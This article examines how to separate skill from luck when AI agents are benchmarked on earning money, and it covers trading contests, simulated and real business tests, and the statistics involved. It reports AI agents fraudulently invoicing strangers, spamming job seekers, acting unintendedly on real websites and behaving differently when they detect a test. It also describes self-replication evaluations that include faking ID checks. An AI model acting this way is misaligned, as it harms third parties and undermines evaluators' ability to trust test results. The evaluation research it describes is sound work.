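# Telling skill from luck when AI agents are benchmarked on earning money

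## Why profit is proposed as a test of AI agents, and what luck does to it

A profit benchmark gives an AI agent some money and a way to earn more, then scores the agent by what it has at the end. An AI agent here means a language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, running in a loop. The model picks an action, such as sending an email or placing a trade, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next one. In the last two years, researchers and start-ups have put such agents in charge of simulated vending machines, trading accounts and small real businesses. They usually publish the results as a ranking, with the richest agent first.

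Profit is a noisy measure of ability. An agent may make money because it decided well or because the market rose while it held assets, and the final balance looks the same either way. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1960s, when they began asking whether professional fund managers had any skill, and they developed most of the tools for judging AI agents.

### A test of ability and a test of danger

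The best-known proposal for a profit test comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division. He wanted a successor to the Turing test of 1950, which a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell it from a person in a text chat. Language models had come close to passing, and Suleyman complained in an interview reported by Fortune (2023) that the test doesn't show whether a system can plan. *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023) proposes instructing an AI to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting from $100,000. The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A human could still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the papers.

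By January 2026 the wording had changed slightly. Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, quoted Suleyman asking whether an agent could do this "legally". The quoted version no longer mentions the retail platform, so an agent could try anything lawful, including financial speculation.

Safety researchers want a money test for a different reason. A model that can pay for its own computers may be able to keep running after its developers want it to stop. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, turned this worry into a definition. They worked at the Alignment Research Center, in the evaluations team that later became the independent organization METR, and they tested agents built on GPT-4 and an early Claude. They defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) as the ability to do all of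 the following without help:

- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by cybercrime;
- turn that income, or anything else it has, into more computing power;
- install its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on new machines, and improve itself;
- notice that a strategy is failing and switch to another.

Money comes first on the list. Every new copy of an agent needs computing power, which costs money. Yet none of the team's twelve tasks required an agent to earn an income. The closest tasks were setting up a Bitcoin wallet and stealing a consenting student's university password with a fake email. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

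The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, released in 2025, covers money in more detail. It has 20 evaluations made up of 65 tasks (a figure caption in the announcement gives 86), covering four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, copying the model onto new computers, obtaining resources, and staying on those computers without coming back under human control. The resource tasks include signing up for a cloud account and faking a selfie with a matching identity card to fool the identity check that banks run on new customers. Models had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely, though the institute expected better image generators to change that soon.

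RepliBench therefore measures the steps that surround earning and doesn't require any agent to stay profitable for months. The institute concludes that a model that cannot do the individual tasks probably cannot replicate, though one that can do them all may still fail to combine them. The scoring is also deliberately generous, because each score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but a model that succeeds on 7% of its attempts would score 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰). This scoring makes sense for a danger test, because a model loose on the internet could try many times, but it would be misleading as a ranking of reliability.

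The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that several of these abilities were improving in controlled, simplified settings. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, success rates on the institute's self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but the institute still thought success in the real world was unlikely at the time.

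The two uses treat crime differently. Suleyman's later wording excludes stolen money, whereas Kinniment and colleagues list cybercrime among the ways an agent might qualify. Money from a successful fraud would therefore count in full in a test of danger, whatever level of earnings is considered alarming, but not in a test of business ability.

### Why money and not marks

One argument for money is that the score has no upper limit. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, Lukas Petersson of the testing company Andon Labs pointed out that a percentage stops at 100 while an agent can always earn more. The company's founders added that many percentage tests "saturate", or stop being useful, well before 100, because some of the remaining questions are faulty and a difference between 92 and 93 means nothing. This argument is stronger for real markets than for simulations, because a simulated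 shop has a fixed number of shelves and a formula for its customers, so its earnings have a maximum, even if no agent has yet come near it.

Another argument is that nobody can memorize the answers. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the post that introduced a live trading contest called Alpha Arena, argues that fixed tests soon end up in models' training data. Ross's *Zero alpha* adds that testing a closed model requires sending the questions to the company that owns it, which can then train on them. Tomorrow's share prices are in no training set, but a tester who replays last year's prices loses this advantage entirely, because models have already been trained on them. ThinkAdvisor (2026) gives the example of a model that replays March 2020 in 2026 with the outcome already in its training data.

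Finally, earning money takes a long chain of actions, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation built at Andon Labs, was designed to test whether agents can sustain such a chain. An agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its vending machine, and has to order stock by email, fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each step is simple, but the agent has to keep acting sensibly for 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, averaged $2,217.93 over five runs, against $844.05 for the one human who tried. But its worst run finished at $476, below the starting sum, and in another mishap the model misread a delivery date, decided that the business had failed and tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee. Models have improved a great deal since, and in the successor test they now last the full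 simulated year. Backlund and Petersson also note that many hypothetical dangerous scenarios require an AI to acquire capital, so the same score can also serve as a measure of dangerous capability.

### What an observed profit is made of

None of these arguments deals with luck. To deal with it one has to take the profit apart:

observed profit = skill + factor exposure + shared luck of the period + luck of the single run

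Skill is the part of an agent's expected profit that comes from its own decisions and would recur in a new test. Factor exposure is how much a portfolio moves with the market or with a known style such as growth stocks; in the sum, it means the money that movement brought in. A period is a stretch of market or business history shared by all agents tested in it, and a run is one complete attempt by one agent.

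Suppose an agent trades $10,000 for a year and finishes with $12,300. Government bills, which carry almost no risk, would have paid $400, so there is $1,900 to explain. One possible explanation goes like this:

| Part | What happened | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Factor exposure | The market beat government bills by 10 points, and the agent's holdings moved 1.2 times as much as the market | $1,200 |
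| Shared luck of the period | One industry, which all the tested agents happened to favor, had a surprisingly good year | $300 |
| Luck of the single run | One purchase went through an hour before good news | $200 |
| Skill | The agent read company reports better than other traders did | $200 |

A tester can see the final balance and the market's return, and can estimate the first row from them, but nobody can see how the remaining $700 divides among the other rows. If the tester restarts the same agent many times in the same year, changing only the seed (the random setting that makes two such runs differ), the lucky purchase averages out. All of those runs still include the industry's good year, so the tester can remove its effect only by using a different period.

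Three other things distort the total, and unlike luck, they may not shrink with more runs. The first is foreknowledge, or look-ahead, in which the agent uses information that did not exist or was not public at the time of the decision. A model that has memorized a crash will avoid it in every rerun. The second is selection, in which someone chooses which results to publish. The third is rule-breaking, which brings in money the agent had no right to. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and an order to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. The company voided the invoices and no model had any revenue, but if one careless recipient had paid, Qwen could have ranked first for sales.

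The case of Truth Terminal shows how readily people skip all this. Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, a newsletter post about Suleyman's test, presents it as proof that an AI can pass. Truth Terminal was an agent that posted on X, and in 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. It began to promote a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that trades mostly on jokes and attention; the coin's market value went past $800 million, and the agent's wallet past $1 million. That is a twentyfold gain, twice what Suleyman asked for. Perhaps the agent's posts did cause some of it. But this was one run, during one craze, and readers heard of it because it worked. The post gives no count of the agents that promoted coins nobody bought, and without that count the gain is very weak evidence of skill. (An agent can also multiply its money tenfold by plain gambling, with a probability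 that is not small.)

### The terms, with numbers

A return is the gain divided by the starting money, so the trading agent above had a return of 23%. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, roughly their typical distance from the average, and is usually given per year. If the agent's volatility is 20% and its returns follow a bell curve, its return will be within 20 percentage points of its average in about two years out of three.

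The Sharpe ratio divides the average return above the risk-free rate by the volatility, which measures risk. Here the ratio is (23 − 4) / 20 = 0.95. An agent with the same return and twice the volatility would get 0.475.

Alpha is the average return left after subtracting what the portfolio's factor exposures would have earned. Varma, in *The Emperor Has No Benchmark*, traces it to a regression that the economist Michael Jensen ran in 1968. In its simplest form the regression fits a line,

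agent's return − risk-free rate = alpha + beta × (market return − risk-free rate) + noise,

where beta measures how strongly the agent's holdings move with the market. With the numbers above, 19 = alpha + 1.2 × 10, so alpha is 7 points, or $700. Only $200 of that was skill in the example. People often use "alpha" and "skill" as synonyms, and over a short record they can be far apart. There is an older objection too, which Varma credits to Richard Roll in 1977: the true market includes every asset there is, down to houses and people's earning power, so any index is a stand-in for it. A different stand-in gives a different alpha.

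The standard error measures how far an average would typically move if one repeated the whole test. For independent runs, it is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of runs. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, three current models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help, and after 77 hours all fifteen had lost money. The five run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lost $18, $30, $81, $254 and $64. The average loss is $89, the standard deviation is $95, and the standard error is $95 / √5 = $43.

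A t-statistic divides an estimate, or a difference between two averages, by its standard error. Researchers commonly consider chance a poor explanation once t reaches about 2, or about 2.4 when there are only five results on each side. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second to Astra. It lost $203 on average, $113 more than Astra, and the standard error of that difference is $88, so t = 1.3. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in four, so the order of first and second place is close to uninformative. Google's Gemini 4 Neon lost $256 on average, and its gap to Astra gives t = 3.1, which is above both thresholds.

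Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Astra made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising, while Fable made 11 of the experiment's 12 sales. The t-statistic of 3.1 reflects a real difference in how much the models spent, but it is not evidence that Astra can run a business.

A null model, which is a simulated agent without skill, would have made this plain. Testers use one to find out what chance alone, or no effort, would produce. The simplest one here leaves its $1,000 in the bank and scores $0, which is higher than the score of any of the fifteen businesses.

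Margins can be just as thin in simulated tests. On the September 2026 leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, Claude Opus 5 was second at $11,181.87 ± $2,094 and the older Claude Opus 4.7 was third at $10,936.76 ± $1,181, each over five runs. A new set of runs could easily reverse their $245 difference, whether the ± figures are standard deviations or standard errors. GPT-6 Astra led both by more than $4,300, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

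### A thousand agents without skill

The usual null model for trading is a coin flip. Suppose 1,000 agents choose at random, each with an even chance of beating the market in any year. About 500 will beat it in the first year, about 250 in both of the first two years, and about 31 in each of the first five (1,000 / 2⁵ = 31.25). About 31 others will lose to it in all five years. If the agents choose independently, there is a 62% chance that at least one beats the market in each of the first ten years.

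Any one of the 31 looks impressive alone, since the odds against its record were 31 to 1, but the record is much weaker evidence of skill when 999 other agents were tested too. Real agents are also seldom independent. Many run on the same few models, read the same news and buy the same things, so when one has a lucky year, many others do too. The average number of perfect records across tests is still 31, but the number in any one test might be none or several hundred.

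A test this strict also rejects many skilled agents. The probability that a test detects skill of a given size is called its power. Suppose an agent is skilled enough to beat the market in six years out of ten, which would be remarkable. Its chance of five wins in a row is 0.6⁵, so the test's power is only about 8%. A tester who demands a perfect five years therefore passes about 3% of agents with no skill and rejects about 92% of agents this skilled. Five yes-or-no results carry very little information, whatever the pass mark. The tester can get more by measuring the size of the gains and by using more results.

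### Why mutual funds are the closest precedent

A mutual fund pools the savings of many people and pays a manager to invest them. Researchers who study these funds face the coin-flipping problem. With thousands of managers, some will have excellent records whatever their ability. The records are also short. A manager with ten years in the job has only ten annual results and has perhaps lived through two or three kinds of market. Managers and fund companies also have a reason to look skilled, because savers send their money to last year's winners and the companies earn fees on the money they hold. A company can advertise the funds that did well and quietly close the others.

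AI agents resemble the managers on all of these points, mostly to a greater degree. Anyone can create a new agent in a minute by writing a new prompt. The agents' track records span only days, 72 hours at Bottleneck Labs and 77 at Andon Labs. Live trading contests also tend to be brief, perhaps because the agents mostly lose money, as ThinkAdvisor suggests, and because many organizers are individuals or start-ups hoping to use the contests to launch another product.

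The comparison with fund managers is imperfect. Luck in a single run is much easier to deal with for AI agents, because a tester can run the same agent a hundred times in the same week, while a manager's year can't be repeated. Foreknowledge is much harder to deal with, because a model tested on 2008 may have been trained on newspapers from 2009, which a manager hired in 2008 could not have read. The mutual fund methods also assume that there is a market return to subtract. There is one for an agent that trades shares, but no index shows what an ordinary seller of same-day funeral programs, the product of one of Fable's businesses, would have made that week. The tester has to construct that comparison.

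## Choosing an earning task that can show skill

The earning task mostly determines how hard that comparison is to construct. Testers have used four kinds of task so far: live trading, betting on events, running a business (simulated or real), and doing paid jobs one at a time. They differ in what is random, whether a tester can repeat the test, how many independent decisions a run contains, and whether an agent's profit depends on how good its competitors are.

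Independent decisions matter because luck averages out only over outcomes that can vary separately. An agent that buys the same share on a hundred consecutive days has made something close to a single bet.

| Task | What is random | Can the tester repeat it? | Independent decisions in a run | Does profit depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live trading | Prices | Many copies can trade at once, but the same weeks never return | Few, because assets move together | Almost entirely |
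| Betting on past matches | Match results | Yes, with the same results each time | At most a few hundred bets | Only through odds set at the time |
| Simulated business | Simulated customers and suppliers | Yes, as often as the budget allows | Thousands of steps that build on one another | No, unless agents share a location |
| Real business | Customers, advertising prices, the season | No | A few products and sales | Partly |
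| Piecework | Choice of jobs, graders' opinions | Yes | One per job | No, if the tester hands out the jobs |

In every row, the agent's seed adds further randomness.

### Live trading

In the first season of Alpha Arena, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each and let them trade on a cryptocurrency exchange for about 17 days, from October 18 to November 3, 2025. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts for betting on a price rising or falling, usually with a larger position than the trader's own money could buy. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices and technical indicators for six cryptocurrencies, but no news, and chose whether to buy, bet on a fall, hold or close a position.

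According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had $5,799 left, Gemini 2.5 Pro $5,445, Grok 4 $4,208 and GPT-5 $4,126. Together the six turned $60,000 into $42,298, a loss of 30%.

Each model had one account, so the results don't show how much two accounts run by the same model would have differed. A log that Nof1 published suggests the difference could have been large. Claude was up 23% a little over two days into the season but ended it down 42%.

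The number of decisions is misleading because many decisions can belong to the same bet. In the same log, Claude bought Bitcoin, then received fresh data 443 times over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes and held every time, which amounts to one bet. It also held Ether and XRP, again betting on a rise. Cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together, so the three positions were close to a single bet. A season with thousands of model calls may contain only a few dozen separate bets.

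Nof1 acknowledged most of this in its post, warning that "early successes may be the result of luck" and listing the small sample, the short period and the influence of the prompt among the season's flaws. Small changes in the prompt had altered the models' trading considerably. ForkLog reports that the company planned to run several prompts and several variations of each model in parallel the next season. This would average out the luck of a single run, but the results would still depend on market conditions during the period, which all the accounts would share.

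A short season can still reveal models' trading habits. In test runs before the launch, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro bet on falling prices much more often than the other models, and Claude hardly ever did. A habit like this shows up across trades whether or not they make money, so a tester needs far less data to detect it than to detect a difference in profit.

### Why a better trader can earn less

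In trading, before costs, whatever one trader gains above the market return, other traders must lose. The economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French call this equilibrium accounting, and more data cannot change it.

Suppose all the shares in a market are worth $100 million. Index funds, which hold every share in proportion to its value, own $60 million of them, and traders who pick their own shares own the other $40 million. If the market rises by 10%, the index funds gain $6 million and the traders as a group gain the remaining $4 million, which is also 10%. If AI agents manage $10 million of the traders' money and gain 14%, the other $30 million can gain only $2.6 million, or 8.7%. The agents' extra $400,000 comes at the other traders' expense. After fees, the traders as a group fall behind the index funds.

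(The sum is not perfectly zero in practice. Index funds sometimes have to trade when the index changes, and a patient trader can profit from that.)

Traders in perpetual futures don't even have a market return to share. Every contract has a buyer and a seller, and before exchange fees, one side gains what the other loses. Most of the $17,702 that the six models lost in Alpha Arena therefore went to other traders or to the exchange.

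A trading score therefore depends on the opposition. Suppose each trader has an ability score, and an agent's yearly alpha in percentage points is one tenth of the gap between its own score and the average score of the traders it faces. An agent with a score of 70, facing an average of 50, has an alpha of 2 points, or 1 point after trading costs of 1 point. A year later its successor scores 90, but by then most other traders also use good models, and their average is 85. The successor's alpha is half a point, so it loses half a point a year after costs, even though it is a much better trader than its profitable predecessor.

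This problem affects comparisons between years but not rankings within one season, because all the agents in a season face the same opposition. If the profits of AI traders fell from 2026 to 2028, a reader couldn't tell whether the models had become worse or everyone else had become better.

### Betting on matches already played

A benchmark can avoid a changing opponent by using one from the past. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a bankroll, historical football data and the bookmakers' real odds for the 2023–24 English Premier League season. On each of 120 matchdays, the agent saw the odds, could write code to build or improve a forecasting model, and placed its bets. It then received the results and moved to the next matchday. The odds don't react to the agent, and agents tested years apart face the same ones. Provided that the agents don't already know the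 results, a rising score means rising ability.

The bookmaker's margin determines how often a bettor must be right to break even. If two outcomes are equally likely, fair odds would pay £2 for every £1 staked on the winner. A bookmaker might pay £1.90. These odds imply a probability of 1/1.90 = 52.6% for each outcome. The two add up to 105.3%, a margin of 5.3%, which is the average in KellyBench. At these odds, someone who bets at random gets back an average of 95p for each £1 staked, and a bettor has to be right 52.6% of the time to break even.

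The five models, all from late 2025 or early 2026, did not clear this bar. Each played the season five times.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Strategy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 12.7% |

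The last column comes from a checklist that professionals from betting funds helped write. Models can earn up to 52 points for sound methods, such as adjusting the size of bets to the estimated advantage or treating newly promoted teams separately. Gemini had the least sophisticated strategies of the five models, but one of its runs gained 33.7%, almost as much as the best run of all. That run alone would have been a badly misleading measure of its skill. When Grady and colleagues simulated 50,000 further seasons by redrawing Opus 4.6's daily results, about a third ended in profit, although the model lost money on average.

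The strategy score is less exposed to luck than the return, because it depends on what the agent did and not on match results. Runs with 11 to 18 points went bankrupt about 8% of the time, and runs with 5 or fewer about 55%. Part of that relationship is built in, because the checklist gives points for careful bet sizes. The checklist also reflects its writers' opinions of how to bet, so an agent with a better idea might get no credit for it. The score still seems well worth having as a second measure alongside profit.

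Five runs through one season also provide less evidence than they appear to, because they all contain the same matches. Grady and colleagues note that their significance tests may therefore overstate the differences between models. The season itself was unusual, with 3.28 goals per match against a historical average of 2.67, and 82 draws instead of the usual 97 or so. An agent that tended to overrate draws would have lost more than usual on them in every run, and might have done better in a season with fewer goals and more draws. Individual bets are not fully independent either. In 22 of the 25 runs the agent had no general method for promoted teams, so it could repeat the same mistake whenever one of them played.

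If doing nothing beats every agent on an earning task, the task can show that the agents lack skill, but it has trouble distinguishing a cautious agent from a capable one. For that, it needs evidence that someone can do better. KellyBench requires at least one bet per matchday but allows bets of a penny, so an agent that bets pennies all season finishes with a return of about zero and beats all five models. One GPT-5.4 run reached this conclusion halfway through and switched to penny bets. Doing nothing also beat every business in Make Me a Million-Bench. KellyBench has only thin evidence that someone can do better. A human with two years of experience in football models gained 5.1% from 39 bets, but by the human's own estimated probabilities, such a strategy would lose money in 38% of seasons.

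### Simulated shops and real ones

A simulated business has no other traders to take money from. In Vending-Bench 2, if every model becomes twice as good at bargaining with suppliers, every model earns more. The scores have in fact risen steadily: Andon Labs fits a line through the record-holders up to September 2026 and finds a gain of $822 a month. (A series of records can only go up, which flatters the fit.)

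By mid-November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484.21, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's $15,514.70, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Their $970 gap is smaller than the ± $1,074 reported with Astra's average. Even if that figure is a standard deviation, and Carbon's runs vary as much as Astra's, t is only about 1.4 with five runs each. Both models reached about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could reach in the year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores.

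A run produces 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but they are not independent results, because early mistakes carry over into later decisions. Backlund and Petersson found that models in the original Vending-Bench rarely recovered once a run had gone wrong. It is therefore safest to count each run's final balance as one result. Simulated runs are fairly cheap. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a simulated year cost $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. One KellyBench season cost about $2,000 with a model of GPT-5.4's level. For $10,000, the stake of one Alpha Arena account, a tester could run about five KellyBench seasons or 96 simulated years of Vending-Bench with Sol.

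Competition comes back as soon as agents share a location. In Vending-Bench Arena each agent runs a machine at the same place and can undercut the others. Andon Labs ran three models both ways:

| Model | Alone, average of six runs | Against the other two, average of four games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

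Grok earned $1,302 more than Opus when each played alone, but $164 less when they competed. With so few games, the reversal may well be due to chance, but the general drop in earnings probably isn't. The arena score also depends on which three models compete, and it would change if a weaker or more aggressive model replaced one of them.

A simulator is stable, but somebody has to invent its customers and suppliers. Vending-Bench 2 has suppliers who quote absurd prices or go out of business, customers who demand refunds, and sales that depend on the weekday, the season, the weather and the price. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the test, and 新智元 quotes output in which it recalled from the original paper that each product has a price elasticity (how sharply sales fall when the price rises), a reference price and a basic sales figure. That knowledge can reduce pricing to algebra, using a formula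 that a real shopkeeper doesn't have. Suppose a can costs the agent $1 and sells 10 a day at $2, and sales are inversely proportional to the square of the price. The daily profit in dollars is 40 × (price − 1) / price², which peaks at $10 when the price is $2.

Fable recognized the test and finished twelfth, with $9,628.48. It suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks Fable's reluctance to take risks explains only part of the poor result. In Make Me a Million-Bench, where the businesses are real, the same model spent heavily on advertising. The two tasks differ in too many ways for this contrast to prove anything, but it fits the suspicion that Fable's simulated score partly measures how it behaves when it thinks the money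 is fake.

Real customers do strange things that few designers would put into a simulator. When Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and the shop lost money over time.

A real business also produces very little data about profit. The fifteen businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench together made 12 sales, in the weeks before Christmas, when demand is unusual. The winner had concluded that doing nothing would pay best. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports Andon Labs' comment that this conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data.

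A tester should record clicks and sales as well as the final profit, because these smaller events can get more out of such a trial. Faisal reports that Fable turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into purchases, while human-run businesses typically manage about 4%. Eleven sales at this rate mean about 650 clicks. If the clicks are independent, the standard error is √(0.017 × 0.983 / 650), or about half a percentage point, which puts the shortfall at more than four standard errors. So the same 77 hours that could not separate Fable from Astra on profit provide fairly good evidence that Fable's sites sold less well than usual. The comparison is a bit unfair to Fable, whose businesses were days old, and clicks spread over five websites are not quite independent.

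### Paid piecework

In piecework, the agent receives a job, delivers the result and earns the fee if the work is good enough. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, contains 240 completed freelance projects from fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human graders compare the agent's work with the work the original client paid for, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. At launch, the best agent passed six of the projects (2.5%). That score is out of date, but the design still has statistical advantages.

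Each project starts afresh, so failing one doesn't affect the other 239. An agent that succeeds on six of the 240 projects has a success rate of 2.5%, with a standard error of √(0.025 × 0.975 / 240), or one percentage point. For an agent that passes half of the projects, the standard error is 3.2 points. The tester doesn't need to subtract market movements, and can price each project at the fee the freelancer earned. Adding up fees instead of counting projects loses some precision, because a single $10,000 project then weighs as much as fifty $200 projects.

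Piecework leaves out most of the business, since the agent doesn't have to find the client, agree on a price or decide which jobs to refuse. The fees are also those that people earned before agents could do the work. In an open marketplace, thousands of capable agents would bid against each other and push the fees down, so earnings could fall while ability rises, as in trading. Unlike in trading, clients would get cheaper work, and one side's gains would not have to equal the other's losses.

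### Live tests against simulated ones

A live test rules out memorized answers and includes difficulties that simulations tend to omit. Nof1 used real money because a practice account hides both problems with carrying out trades and "adverse selection", the tendency of an order to go through just when the other party knows something the agent doesn't.

Agents may also behave differently in tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task. When the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a single artificial task, and peralice calls them tentative. If they hold more widely, a simulated business would give too favorable a picture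 of how a model earns money in the real world.

Live tests, however, involve people who never agreed to take part. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam, and the seven agents together sent 2,797 unwanted emails. In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after Claude took unintended actions on real websites. During such a suspension, a company can run only simulated earning tests in house. Andon Labs tried to limit the harm by forbidding its real businesses to contact strangers. That seems right, but it also changes the task. All 12 sales came through Google Ads, so the results concern businesses that can find customers only by paying for them.

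Live results are also slow to collect and impossible to repeat exactly. It is sensible to develop and compare agents in simulation, where a run costs a few hundred dollars and hurts no one, then use a small live test to check whether the simulated ranking holds. A useful compromise for trading is to have agents see live prices and record their orders without sending them. A hundred copies can do this in the same week. Agents then can't know the outcomes in advance or harm others, but the problem that Nof1 raised about practice accounts remains. Grady and colleagues plan to move KellyBench to live matches once models begin to do well on past matches.

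### Matching the task to the claim

Before choosing the task, a tester should write down the claim and work out what would have to vary for a test to be able to show the claim to be false. The task has to vary that and keep everything else as constant as possible.

- To claim that one model runs a business better than another, the tester can use a simulator with the same conditions for both and many runs of each. The claim then covers businesses like the simulated one.
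- To claim that models earn more than they did a year ago because they have improved, the tester needs opponents that stay the same, such as a fixed simulator or old betting odds. Live trading profits cannot support this claim.
- To claim that an agent can beat the market, only a market will do, over several different periods and with the market's own return subtracted.
- To claim that a model can do work people pay for, a large set of separate jobs gives the most information per dollar.
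- To claim that a model could pay its own way, the tester needs real customers and has to deduct the computing bill. The seven agents at Bottleneck Labs spent about $360 on real transactions and about $2,800 on running the models, and Faisal points out that the published losses in Make Me a Million-Bench leave the cost of computing out altogether.

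## Working out how many runs, periods and bets are needed

Before running a test, a tester can estimate how much data it needs with a short calculation. The estimate depends on the smallest amount of skill worth finding, how much results vary by luck, and how often the tester is willing to be wrong. For trading, the amount of data needed is usually discouragingly large.

### From a Sharpe ratio to a number of years

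If an agent's returns are independent from year to year, their average over T years has a standard error of volatility / √T. Dividing the average return above the risk-free rate by this standard error gives the t-statistic:

t = average excess return / (volatility / √T) = Sharpe ratio × √T

The Sharpe ratio is therefore a t-statistic in different units. Pav (2021, *Notes on the Sharpe ratio*) thinks most practitioners don't know this.

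If an agent's true Sharpe ratio is 0.6, its expected t-statistic reaches 2 after (2 / 0.6)² ≈ 11 years. But luck typically moves the t-statistic up or down by about 1, so about half of all such agents would still be below 2 at that point, which means the test has a power of only about 50%. For a power of 80%, the expected t-statistic has to be 0.84 above the exact threshold of 1.96, because a normally distributed variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean only 20% of the time. The expected t-statistic therefore has to be 2.8, which takes (2.8 / 0.6)² ≈ 22 years.

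This calculation uses a two-sided 5% test, which detects a difference, in one direction or the other, in 5% of cases where none exists. The sample sizes below use the same test and 80% power unless stated otherwise.

In *What survives honest evaluation* (Gencay, 2026), time-series momentum, a trend-following strategy and one of the best documented in finance, gained 55% over nine years of real prices, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.49. Its t-statistic was 0.49 × √9 = 1.5, so even this record is compatible with luck. A portfolio with random weights gained 23% over the same period. Gencay chose nine years as long enough to confirm a Sharpe ratio of about 0.7. It is long enough in the sense that t would average about 2, but 80% power would require a true ratio of 0.93.

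Recording the same returns more often hardly helps. A month has about 21 trading days, so daily data contain 21 times as many observations as monthly data, but the daily Sharpe ratio is √21 times smaller than the monthly one, and the two effects cancel. Making more independent bets shortens the test. Suppose the average gain on a bet is 4% of the bet's standard deviation. An agent that makes 100 such bets a year has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.04 × √100 = 0.4, and the test takes 49 years. With 10,000 independent bets a year, the ratio is 4 and the test takes six months. This is why, as Gencay notes, high-frequency trading firms can demonstrate their skill within months.

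The rule also gives the smallest skill that a test of fixed length can reliably detect. Alpha Arena's first season lasted 17 days, or 0.047 years, so a model would have needed a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.8 / √0.047, or about 13, to meet that threshold. Gencay advises reviewers to suspect that a strategy with a two-digit Sharpe ratio had access to future information, so a season that short can reliably detect skill only at levels that reviewers should doubt.

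The uncertainty of an observed ratio follows from a formula that Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived:

standard error = √((1 + SR² / 2) / n)

Here n is the number of returns and SR is the Sharpe ratio per return, not per year. The trading agent in the first section had a yearly ratio of 0.95. With 12 monthly returns, its monthly ratio is 0.95 / √12 = 0.27, with a standard error of 0.29. The standard error of the yearly ratio is 1.02, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.0 to 2.9. Intervals for real agents are about as wide. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found that those of 26 entries on a trading leaderboard typically spanned 3.9 units.

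### The same calculation for alpha

After a tester subtracts what an agent's factor exposures would have earned, the remaining returns still fluctuate. Their standard deviation per year is the residual volatility, and it takes the place of total volatility in the rule:

years needed = (2.8 × residual volatility / alpha)²

Wang reports a median standard error of 7.2% a year for alphas each estimated from about one year of trading. With one year of data, the standard error of alpha roughly equals the residual volatility, so 7.2% is a reasonable value for an agent that trades large American shares. Detecting an alpha of 3% a year then takes (2.8 × 7.2 / 3)², or about 45 years, while detecting an alpha of 14% takes about two years.

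A fund manager with a true alpha of 3% a year would be exceptional, but nobody could prove it from the returns alone within a normal career. The same calculation applies to AI agents, which have even less time to build a track record because developers replace a model long before two years have passed, let alone 45.

### More seeds or more periods

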